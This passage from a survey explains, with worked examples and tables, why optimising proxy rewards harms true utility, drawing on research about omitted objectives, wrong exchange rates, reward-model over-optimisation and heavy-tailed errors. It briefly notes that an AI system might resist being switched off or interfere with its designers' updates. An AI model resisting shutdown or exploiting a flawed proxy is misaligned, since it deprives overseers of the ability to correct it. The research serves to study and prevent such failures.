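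Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximising it drives y to zero and leaves 19 of the 20 units of budget for 2^x, which puts x at 4.25. True utility is then also 4.25, wherever the optimisation began. The table adds an intermediate point, assuming the robot uses up any spare budget before it takes resources from y.

| Start | True utility at the start | After spending the spare budget on x | At the end |
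|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

Maximising x from (3, 3) leaves people 1.75 worse off than if they had done nothing, while maximising it from (2, 2) leaves them 0.25 better off. Even in the second case, the robot goes much too far, because it gives up two units of beauty for the last quarter-unit of happiness.

Neth draws two objections to compactness from this example. One is that the condition is too weak to explain why proxies fail. The example satisfies compactness, yet maximising the proxy improves on the start at (2, 2), because the floor stops the robot from taking more from y. If the floor were at −1, maximising x would end with a true utility of about 3.29, and both starts would lead to a loss. If it were at −100, true utility would end near −96. Theorem 2 therefore implies that omitting an objective would be terrible if things could get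 bad enough, but designers still have to find out whether they can.

Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If utility can't fall below some number, then every state the resource constraint allows is at least that good. Since the condition ignores the floors, these states extend to infinity and the set isn't compact. Neth applies an S-shaped function to x + y that squeezes all values between 0 and 1. The ranking of states doesn't change, so the best state is still (3.32, 3.32) and maximising x still leads to the same corner. Compactness now fails, although the proxy does the same damage. Some philosophers also reject unbounded utility functions because they cause trouble in decisions under uncertainty, so a theory of over-optimisation shouldn't depend on them.

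### Balance in place of compactness

Neth proposes two conditions that use the actual floors. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one omitted objective is above its floor in every feasible state with the highest true utility. By Theorem 1, a robot that maximises the proxy puts all the omitted objectives at their floors, so it can't end in a best state when Minimal Balance holds. In the two-good example, y is 3.32 in the best state, so Minimal Balance holds from either start.

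He compares the objectives to people bargaining over a fixed sum. The proxy corresponds to the best deal for those in the room. A settlement that was fair to everyone would probably give something to at least one of the people who were absent.

Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It requires some omitted objective to be above its floor now, and every feasible state with that objective at its floor to be worse than the present one. Theorem 1 then implies that full optimisation leaves people worse off than they are today. Unlike compactness, Actual Balance correctly distinguishes the two cases. It holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, because no feasible state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2), which is worth only 4.

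The new conditions also assume less about how people measure value. Actual Balance depends only on the ranking of states, so squeezing utility between 0 and 1 doesn't affect it. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best.

Actual Balance does this by nearly assuming the conclusion. Theorem 1 puts the omitted objective at its lowest value, and Actual Balance states that any such outcome is worse than the present. The dispute is then over whether the present world satisfies Actual Balance. Neth thinks it plausible that the world is at least somewhat well-rounded, and that there is some reason for the way things are. In his example of a university department, publishing more papers might be worth a slight loss of significance in each, but no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing significance altogether. The argument is persuasive for objectives that are currently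 at a good level and that people can't do without, but weaker when the starting point is poor. A hospital with long queues and pleasant waiting rooms could maximise the number of patients it treats, let the waiting rooms decay completely, and still be better than before.

### Harm without an omitted objective

A fixed proxy can also do severe harm when true reward is bounded above and below. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that it remains unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid. Their own model, by contrast, has no list of objectives and no budget. True reward lies between −1 and 1, and the agent knows its environment well enough to find the best policy for its proxy.

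Marklund and colleagues compare a robot whose policy is an untrained neural network with a highly capable robot that maximises an arbitrary reward. The first falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. The second may rearrange the world into something worthless to people. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between these two levels, and they prove a minimum for how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain to keep a capable agent above the threshold. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first factor grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and the second is one divided by the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome.

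Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the term for the arbitrary reward, which is its expected true value plus half the standard deviation, is 0.01. The first factor is then about 2.3 bits. If no outcome can be attained with a probability above one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a lot of information for human judges to supply, but far less than the millions or billions of terabytes that Marklund and colleagues calculate for a coding agent. Their figure is so large because they assume that identifying even one safe outcome takes terabytes, which requires safe outcomes to be extraordinarily rare. Their main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. An extension allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Whether the result is alarming therefore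 depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how far human preferences generalise.

### Remedies within the model

The most direct remedy, described by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, is to have the robot keep every omitted objective at its starting value. The proxy is then the true utility function with those values filled in, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In the two-good example, a robot that must leave y unchanged reaches a true utility of 6.58 when it starts at (3, 3) and 6 when it starts at (2, 2), both much better than 4.25.

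Holding constant a large set of things that nobody has listed is difficult, and it may not even be desirable. Another referee of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper gave the example of a growing tree whose height isn't in the proxy. To keep the height constant, the robot would have to keep cutting the tree. The remedy therefore suits a world in which nothing changes unless the robot changes it.

The second remedy lets the human step in at regular intervals to replace the proxy or switch the robot off. This isn't enough by itself, because between interventions a robot could destroy a huge amount of an omitted objective for a tiny gain in a listed one. Only switching it off immediately is safe in the worst case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, one that never changes the objectives more than it must to reach a given proxy value. Such a robot still takes resources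 from omitted objectives, but it uses all of them on listed ones.

With an efficient robot, the human should list the objectives that currently have the highest sensitivities. Near the present state, the robot can then only move resources to where they do more good, so any increase in the proxy increases true utility. As the listed objectives grow, their sensitivities fall, and the human has to write a new list. For the recommender, the first list would contain revenue and engagement quality, each with a sensitivity of 0.5. If the system ran past the peak until both objectives reached 6, their sensitivity would fall to 0.083, below the 0.134 for diversity and well-being, so the designers should switch to that pair.

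The human must update the list before the robot leaves the region where the guarantee holds, and the robot mustn't interfere with the updates. The writer of the Alignment Newsletter's summary found it interesting that the frequency of updates matters even when the robot could reverse every change it made.

Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. The human lists the objectives with the highest and lowest sensitivities, and the robot holds everything else constant. If utility is concave and the cost function is convex, repeating this leads to the best feasible state. In the recommender example, the designers could first list revenue and diversity, which the robot would move from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5. Doing the same with engagement quality and well-being would then bring the total to its maximum of 20.

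To rank sensitivities, the human has to know how much each objective adds to true utility and how much of the limited resources it uses. The referee with the tree objected that someone with that knowledge could simply give the robot the true utility function. Neth makes the same objection, and adds that designers use proxies because they can't measure some objectives.

The objection slightly overstates what the human needs to know. If the proxy lists a single objective, the human only needs to know which objective currently has the highest sensitivity, because any function that increases with that objective can serve as the proxy. People can often make that judgement roughly. A manager may know that waiting times are a hospital's worst problem without being able to write down a utility function for hospitals. But the judgement still requires comparing all the objectives, and people can't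 include one they haven't thought of.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth himself recommends a strategy that requires less knowledge, which he calls "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, optimise it until true utility starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. They don't need to measure true utility, only to notice whether things are improving. From (3, 3) in the two-good example, they would stop at 6.58. The strategy may never reach the best state, and true utility may fall from the first step, but people avoid following the proxy all the way to the corner.

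A decline can be hard to notice because the effects of optimisation may take years to appear, or may fall on things that nobody measures. If life gets worse, the cause may be a natural disaster or an adversary rather than the proxy. An AI system may also resist being switched off, but Neth thinks preventing this is probably easier than writing an optimal proxy for every state. He considers the strategy plausible in public policy too, although legal or institutional commitments can keep a failing target in place.

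He rejects a more theoretical solution, requiring only that an agent's preferences be consistent. Decision theorists have proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if it were maximising some utility function, so nobody would have to write one down. But it could be any utility function, including one that gives no weight to human life.

Marklund and colleagues provide some support for stopping early. They start from policies that are best in the absence of information and use KL divergence to limit how far the agent may move from them. They prove that, however little information the designers can convey, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure together do better than the starting policies, as long as those policies aren't all actually equally good. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, shows that a good stopping point exists for some proxy but doesn't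 provide a method for finding it.

### How diminishing returns can both protect and harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is compatible with the argument about the robot on the squares in *When Goodharting is optimal*, though the two seem to conflict, because they concern diminishing returns in different functions. The robot maximises an objective with diminishing returns, which lead it back to the reward it would otherwise have neglected. Proposition 1 concerns the returns in true utility, relative to cost, of objectives that the proxy leaves out. Diminishing returns there help to guarantee that neglecting those objectives becomes disastrous.

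The ten-unit budget, with a floor of zero under each good, shows both effects.

| True value of each good | What the robot maximises | Allocation | True utility | True utility of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(1 + amount) | ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y) | 5 and 5 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| ln(1 + amount) | 0.501x + 0.499y | 10 and 0 | 2.40 | 3.58 |
| ln(1 + amount) | ln(1 + x) | 10 and 0 | 2.40 | 3.58 |
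| amount | x | 10 and 0 | 10 | 10 |

As before, the robot splits the budget between the two goods when its objective includes the diminishing returns of both. When the designers wrote down an objective with constant returns, which is a trade-off proxy, the robot neglects one good.

The third row is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's case. The proxy has diminishing returns in x, but the robot still spends everything on x because the proxy gives no reward for y. Leaving out y does harm because true utility also has diminishing returns. The tenth unit of x adds 0.10 to true utility, while the first unit of y would have added 0.69. In the last row, true utility has constant returns, so a unit adds the same amount wherever it goes and leaving out y does no harm.

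In Armstrong's example with 1,005 variables, diminishing returns both keep the budget evenly spread over the five listed variables and make it harmful to leave the other 1,000 at zero.

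## The view that counting every objective is not enough if the exchange rates are wrong

If designers list everything people value, an optimiser has no omitted objective to take resources from, so the harm that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe can't occur. But Cross and colleagues show that a trade-off proxy, which counts every objective but at the wrong exchange rates, can still do harm. For example, if true utility is 2a + b, people would give up two units of b for one of a, but an agent that maximises a + 2b would give up two units of a for one of b. Neth had suggested studying such proxies.

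### A proxy for every point on the frontier

In the model, researchers train an agent, make sure that its utility function is a trade-off proxy for their own, and then let it optimise the world with increasing power. Both utility functions must be continuous and rise with every objective, and the set of feasible outcomes must be bounded, but the functions and the set can otherwise take any form. The researchers also choose a level of true utility that counts as a catastrophe. A proxy is catastrophic if, for every starting point and method of optimisation, expected true utility ends up at or below that level as the agent's power grows.

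Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic trade-off proxy exists if and only if some point on the Pareto frontier is at or below the chosen level. The "only if" direction is easy to show, because a trade-off proxy always drives the agent to the frontier. If every point there is above the chosen level, no such proxy is catastrophic.

The proof of the other direction starts with a bad point on the frontier, which can be pictured on a graph of two objectives. No feasible outcome lies above the point, to its right, or both, because it would be better on one objective and no worse on the other. The proof draws a downward-sloping curve that stays close to the edges of this empty region and touches the feasible set only at the bad point. Every outcome on the curve gets the same proxy value, and diagonally shifted copies of the curve determine the values of all other outcomes. This proxy rises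 with both objectives, and its only maximum is the bad point.

One example is an agent that manages a restaurant's budget and prepares its meals. It has accurate data on its two objectives, the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients please customers but leave money for fewer meals. At one end of the frontier curve, the agent serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely. By the theorem, some proxy leads to exactly that point even though it rewards satisfaction.

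A proxy can reward every objective and still be highest when one of them is zero. Let a be meals and b customer satisfaction, each as a share of its highest feasible level, and suppose the budget allows any combination with a² + b² of at most 1. The proxy a + b³/2 rises with both objectives. Its value is 0.88 at the balanced outcome (0.71, 0.71), 0.91 at (0.8, 0.6) and 1.00 at (1, 0), which is its maximum. An agent that maximises this proxy therefore leaves no customers satisfied.

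The outcome is bad, but not the worst available, since the restaurant could also have served no meals at all. A trade-off proxy can lead to the worst feasible outcome only if that outcome is incomparable with all the others, meaning that each alternative is better on some objective and worse on another. A diamond-shaped feasible set can have such a point, but Cross and colleagues don't consider the shape very natural. They say the same of feasible sets that rule out even partial catastrophes.

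They also stress that they have proved only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. This matters because a designer would have to make a strange mistake to end up with something like the restaurant proxy. The first tenth of satisfaction adds 0.0005 to it and the last tenth adds 0.14, so its returns to satisfaction increase, while most people would value satisfaction the opposite way. Any smooth proxy that leads to that corner of this frontier must share this oddity, because near the corner the agent can raise satisfaction from 0 to 0.1 by giving up only half a per cent of its meals. It will do so unless the proxy makes the first bit of satisfaction worth almost nothing.

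Estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. Machine learning tends to favour simple functions, so it is natural to give simpler proxies more probability. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions, and Cross and colleagues point out that the choice of language can make any given function's probability arbitrarily large or small.

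### How the frontier's shape governs the loss

On a flat frontier, an ordinary error in the weights is enough to cause a large loss of true utility. Suppose true utility is √a + √b, so both objectives matter equally and have diminishing returns, and the proxy is 0.51a + 0.49b. The flat frontier is a + b = 1 and the rounded one is a² + b² = 1. The table shows how much of the highest attainable true utility an agent loses by maximising this proxy, or one with worse weights.

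| Weights on a and b | Loss on the flat frontier | Loss on the rounded frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 29% | 0.02% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 29% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 29% | 21% |

On the flat frontier, the agent goes to (1, 0), as it did with the ten-unit budget. True utility there is 1, compared with 1.41 for an even split. On the rounded frontier, each further gain in a requires giving up more b than the last, so with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 the agent stops at about (0.72, 0.69), where true utility is within 0.0003 of its maximum of 1.68.

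On the rounded frontier, a small error in the weights causes a loss roughly proportional to its square, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. On the flat frontier, the loss doesn't shrink with the error, and weights of 0.5001 and 0.4999 lose as much as 0.9 and 0.1. Refining the weights would gain nothing unless they became exactly equal, and then the proxy would score the even split and either extreme the same.

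Weights that are nearly right at the start can be badly wrong later. At an even split on the flat frontier, people value small, equal increases in *a* and *b* the same, while the proxy weights *a* 4% more heavily. By the time the agent has reached (0.9, 0.1), *b* has become scarce, and people value a small increase in it three times as much as an equal increase in *a*. The proxy still weights *a* 4% more heavily. Most of the error at that point comes from holding the exchange rate fixed while the true one changes, rather than from the designers' small original error.

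The frontier can be rounded even when the proxy is linear, if each further gain in one objective requires a larger sacrifice in the others. This is the case for the recommender system in the previous section, so a proxy that included all four of its objectives with slightly wrong weights would do little harm. The danger is greatest when an agent can convert one objective into another at a constant rate, as with the ten-unit budget or the robot's turns on the two squares.

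### Outcomes that no weights can reach

A weighted sum also fails if a frontier curves inwards, whatever weights the designers choose. This point comes up in a dispute over *Reward is Enough*, a 2021 paper by the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton. They proposed that maximising a scalar reward, a single number at each step, is enough to produce every ability associated with intelligence. They thought several objectives posed no difficulty because a single number can represent a weighted combination of them.

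Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that such combinations restrict which solutions an agent can find. Where the Pareto frontier curves inwards, it may contain optimal trade-offs that no set of weights favours.

Suppose an agent can choose among three policies that score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. All three are on the frontier, since none is at least as good as another on both objectives. If speed has a weight of w and safety 1 − w, the policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4 respectively. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no weighting selects the third, balanced policy. But if true utility is the sum of the square roots of the two scores, the balanced policy has a utility of 4 and the others 3.16 each. An agent would choose the balanced policy if it maximised the lower of the two scores, or if it maximised speed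 subject to a safety score of at least 3.

Some preferences can't be expressed as a single number. Vamplew and colleagues mention lexicographic ordering, in which an agent compares outcomes on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. If both objectives vary continuously, no function that gives each outcome a single number can rank them all this way, because any fixed exchange rate between safety and speed would let a large enough gain in speed make up for a small loss of safety.

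Even where suitable weights exist, they can be hard to find. In an Alignment Forum post on the same argument, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley explain that behaviour can depend on the weights in a highly non-linear way. The flat frontier is an extreme case. In their work on avoiding side effects, they found that for some problems, tuning a single-objective agent to behave safely took much more time and effort than tuning a multi-objective one.

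Non-linear aggregation rules avoid the restriction but complicate training. For example, one rule maximises speed subject to a minimum safety score. An agent may reach the minimum early in an episode and fall below it later, so the rule gives no reward until the episode ends. The agent then has to work out which of its many actions earned that reward. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley would instead give the agent a separate reward for each objective and a utility function for combining them. An agent trained this way can adapt quickly if people's preferences change, because it has kept learning about every objective, but it usually needs more computation.

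This proposal solves the problem of unreachable outcomes, but somebody still has to supply the utility function. If its exchange rates are wrong, the theorem about trade-off proxies still applies. A more flexible rule can reach points on the frontier that no weighted sum would find, including bad points as well as good compromises. For example, the restaurant proxy a + b³/2 leads to the corner of that rounded frontier, which a weighted sum reaches only if it gives satisfaction a weight of zero.

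Randomising between the fast and safe policies removes the inward curve only for people who care about averages. An agent that follows each policy in half its runs averages (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives. But every run still scores (10, 0) or (0, 10), so people who care about how each run turns out get 3.16 every time, when (4, 4) would have given them 4.

### Walls and corners in reinforcement learning

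Reinforcement learning usually measures performance by averages, which give the feasible set a definite shape. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point that represents the policy. When the numbers of states and actions are finite, the points for all possible policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents, whose corners are policies that never randomise.

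A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, where each frequency is weighted by the reward for that action in that state. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space. Maximising it means going as far as possible in that direction, which always leads to a corner, or to several corners that tie. The angle between the directions of a proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree, and it is zero only if they rank all policies the same way.

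Training starts inside the solid and moves roughly in the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. If the angle is below 90 degrees, true reward must also rise at first. When the policy reaches a wall, it has to move along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower true reward. Each new wall changes the direction again and adds another chance that true reward will fall.

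Suppose an agent spends a share a of its time on one task, a share b on another, and is idle for the rest. The feasible set is a triangle with one side along a + b = 1. The true reward is 0.3a + 0.7b, the proxy reward is 0.6a + 0.4b, and the angle between their weight vectors is 33 degrees.

| Stage | a and b | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| At the wall | 0.56 and 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
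| At the corner | 1 and 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

At first, both rewards rise because the agent is using up its idle time. Once none is left, the agent can do more of one task only by doing less of the other, and the proxy's exchange rate determines the outcome.

If the proxy's direction turns gradually away from that of the true reward, the policy that maximises the proxy stays at the same corner until the angle passes a critical value, and then it jumps to another. A slightly worse proxy may therefore make a large difference or none. Karwowski and colleagues illustrate this with a world of two states and two actions.

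To find out how often true reward falls, they generated many small artificial worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent could slip off, branching trees, and worlds of up to 512 states with random connections. For each world they drew two random reward functions and set a random share of the values to zero. They used one function as the true reward and blended it with the other in ten different proportions to make proxies that ranged from close to the true reward to distant from it. They optimised each proxy at increasing levels of pressure and recorded the true reward at each.

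True reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. This figure includes drops of any size. It also depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often true reward would fall for language models or carefully designed proxies.

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop training. The proxy gains less per unit of distance as training proceeds, because each wall deflects the policy further from the proxy's direction. If the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, they should stop when the gain per unit of distance falls below sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's direction vector. Beyond that point, at least one reward function within θ of the proxy would start to fall.

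In the example, the proxy gains 0.72 per unit of distance in the interior and 0.14 along the wall. If the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most 34 degrees, they stop when the gain falls below 0.40, so they stop at the wall and keep a true reward of 0.48. But if the true reward were 0.8a + 0.2b, which is also within 34 degrees of the proxy, it would be 0.54 at the wall and 0.80 at the corner, and stopping would give up about a third of what was attainable. The designers can't tell which of the two rewards is the true one, so the rule protects against the worse case.

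When the researchers applied the rule to their artificial worlds, true reward never fell, but stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of it on average, depending on the size and type of world. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The researchers recommend the method when avoiding a fall in true reward is essential. The method also relies on the assumed limit for the angle, and may give no protection if the real angle is larger.

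This account treats true reward as linear in the frequencies, so small errors in the exchange rates lose little reward. If true reward is 0.49a + 0.51b and the proxy is 0.51a + 0.49b, the agent goes to the wrong corner but gets 0.49 instead of 0.51, a loss of 4%. The loss on the flat frontier is 29% because true utility there has diminishing returns, so neglecting one objective altogether greatly reduces utility. The proof behind the stopping rule doesn't cover true utility with diminishing returns.

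### A proxy that is nearly right everywhere

A short proof appears to show that small errors in a proxy can't do great damage. Suppose the proxy never differs from true utility by more than ε. At the outcome that maximises the proxy, true utility is at most ε below the proxy's value. That value is at least as high as the proxy's value at the truly best outcome, which is at most ε below the true utility there. Maximising the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε of true utility. If the proxy is within 0.01 of true utility everywhere, the loss can't exceed 0.02.

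A large loss therefore requires a large error somewhere. On the flat frontier, the agent lost 0.41, so the proxy must have been wrong by at least 0.207 at some point, which is 15% of the highest attainable utility. Rescaling the proxy or adding a constant can't bring the error below this bound, because neither changes which outcome the agent chooses. The error is large because a straight line is a poor approximation to √a + √b near the ends of the frontier, even with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, which looked almost perfect. If true utility had been 0.5a + 0.5b, a proxy with the same weights would have been within 0.01 of it everywhere, and the agent would have lost nothing.

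The proof thus changes the explanation for the failure more than it refutes the result. A proxy can have the right exchange rates for the present state of the world and still be far off in states where one objective has become scarce. The designers' mistake is to assume that today's rates will still hold in those states. The bound is also only an upper limit. On the rounded frontier, the linear proxy fits true utility badly near the ends too, but the agent stops near the middle and loses almost no true utility.

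To use the bound, designers would need to know that the proxy is accurate everywhere, which tests on a sample of outcomes can't establish. In another model, Cross and colleagues assume that the proxy has only a small probability of differing from true utility by more than a small tolerance on a randomly drawn outcome. They prove that however small the probability and the tolerance, some proxy meets this condition and is still completely catastrophic. Their example matches true utility almost everywhere except for a narrow spike at the worst outcome, which becomes the proxy's maximum. They acknowledge that such a proxy isn't particularly natural.

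In a version with finitely many outcomes, two trains approach a junction with two switches. People rate the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes the trains crash. An agent that agrees about the first three but rates the crash at 1.0 will choose the crash. With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and a single error of this kind would be enough to cause a crash. If people consider some settings perfect, the agent must also underrate all of those before a crash becomes its only top-rated setting, so the test can be less strict.

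Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should limit how strongly an AI system optimises. They point to quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser chooses at random from the top few per cent of actions instead of taking the best one. This works well against an isolated spike. An agent that picks at random from the top 1% of a million settings has about a one in ten thousand chance of choosing the crash. It helps much less when the exchange rates are wrong, because the proxy then overrates a whole region of outcomes. An agent that picks at random from the top 1% of the flat frontier, as ranked by 0.51a + 0.49b, still loses about 25% on average, compared with 29% for one that takes the best.

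## The view that the damage comes from errors at the proxy's extremes

The three accounts so far start from people's objectives and how the proxy scores them. A statistical account instead treats the proxy as true utility plus an error. An optimiser selects the highest-scoring responses, so the damage depends on how large the error on those responses can be.

### The gold-model experiment

In their foundational study of reward over-optimisation, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and compared 100,000 pairs of responses. They used most of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

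For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The slope of this curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), with a value of α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(α − β log d). Its slope is α − β − β log d, so the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. The gain falls to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The following table uses illustrative constants, with α set to 1.

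| Method | β | KL divergence at the peak | Gold score at the peak | KL divergence where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.20 | 6.3 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Best-of-n | 0.10 | 25 | 2.50 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.35 | 41 | 2.24 | 303 |

Under reinforcement learning, the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so lowering β by an eighth doubles the KL divergence at which it occurs.

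Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it successfully predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which rose faster at high KL divergence than their fits implied. This limits forecasts that rely on the proxy alone.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More training comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The researchers tried only two policy sizes, and the larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

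Ordinary random error can't explain the fall in gold score. If the gold score and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score raises the gold score, on average, by a fixed fraction of a point. That fraction is the variance of the gold score divided by the sum of the two variances. If the gold score has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25, the fraction is 0.8. The gold score then rises more slowly than the proxy score but never declines. This is regressional Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues associate with α.

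"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the decline, and so the β term, to extremal Goodhart. Suppose longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data. The model learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps.

If this is right, retraining the reward model on fresh responses should delay the decline. Gao and colleagues calculate the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same after each retraining and that the distances add. Under these assumptions, splitting a run into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log(k) to the final gold score. Four stages would move the peak to four times the distance and make it four times as high. They didn't test the formula, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

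Later work has found the same rise and fall with rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that a second language model checks one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it when policies trained on rubric rewards are tested on tasks outside the training distribution. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists several remedies that researchers have tried: ensembles of reward models, reward models based on information theory, and rubrics with a random subset of their criteria removed at every training step.

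### Why mistakes about the best responses matter most

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much harm a reward model's mistakes do at different levels of quality. In its model, the true reward of a response is its quality rank among the starting policy's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A flawed proxy shuffles these ranks. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy score.

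With a penalty weight of 0.1, the response that the proxy ranks highest gains about 22,000 times as much probability as the one it ranks lowest. The top tenth by proxy score then supplies 63% of the policy's output, and the bottom half less than 1%. The KL divergence is 1.3 however the proxy shuffles the ranks, but the average quality rank, which is also the chance of beating a response from the starting policy, depends on where the mistakes are:

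| Proxy | Average quality rank |
|---|---|
| Ranks every response correctly | 0.90 |
| Reverses the order of the worst half | 0.90 |
| Reverses the order of the best half | 0.60 |

As the penalty weakens, optimising a proxy that ranks the best half in reverse order first raises average quality from 0.5 to about 0.63, then lowers it back towards 0.5. This resembles the rise and fall of the gold score.

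Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from a failure to distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones. Their model supports a weaker claim. If the proxy reverses only the best tenth of responses, average quality cannot end below 0.9. Quality falls severely only if the reward model ranks poor or mediocre responses among the best. Their model also makes the proxy score depend only on true quality, so it can't represent a preference for length among equally good answers.

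The experiments used rubrics written by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The rubrics were then refined by asking what distinguished the two responses in each pair of strong responses. On health questions, the trained model beat a stronger reference model 21.7% of the time with the initial rubrics, 22.4% after refinement with one pair of good responses, 26.5% with one pair of great responses, and 34.4% with four diverse pairs of great responses. GPT-4.1 also judged the comparisons, which may have favoured its own criteria, but the score on a separate medical benchmark rose too, from 0.30 to 0.35.

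### Errors with heavy tails

How often a proxy makes very large errors depends on the tail of the error distribution. A tail is light if the probability of an error larger than x falls at least exponentially as x grows, as it does for a normal distribution, and heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws, in which a tenfold increase in x always divides the probability by the same factor, have heavy tails.

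Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed error. Some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, with no gain in true utility if true utility is light-tailed. Such a policy behaves like the original policy almost all the time and very rarely produces a response with a very large error.

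Suppose that the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy could raise the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, or the chance of an error above a million from one in 10^18 to 0.001%. Either change adds about 15 to the average proxy reward, but the first requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats and the second only about 0.0003. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t) instead, raising it to the same levels adds about 10, and either change requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

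| Threshold | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence, power law | KL divergence, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Under the power law, the policy can keep the same gain while the divergence shrinks towards zero. With the exponential tail, larger errors are so much rarer that the extra divergence needed to make them more likely cancels the benefit of their size.

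Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, then utility grows without limit as the designers weaken the KL penalty. With light tails, enormous errors are so rare that a high proxy reward, the sum of utility and error, usually comes from a response with both high utility and a fairly large error.

"Catastrophic" here means only that true utility ends up no better than under the base policy, which may be perfectly acceptable. The theorem proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which could still allow utility to grow. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level, because once the reward is large, the policy can gain more from making its rare errors more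 extreme than from keeping its ordinary responses good. They note that bounding the reward would prevent this form of failure.

### The tails of real reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and had Starling score 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the chat model's texts were roughly normal, which indicates light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

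Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35, which is more than choosing the best of sixty thousand responses would produce. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavy tail further out.

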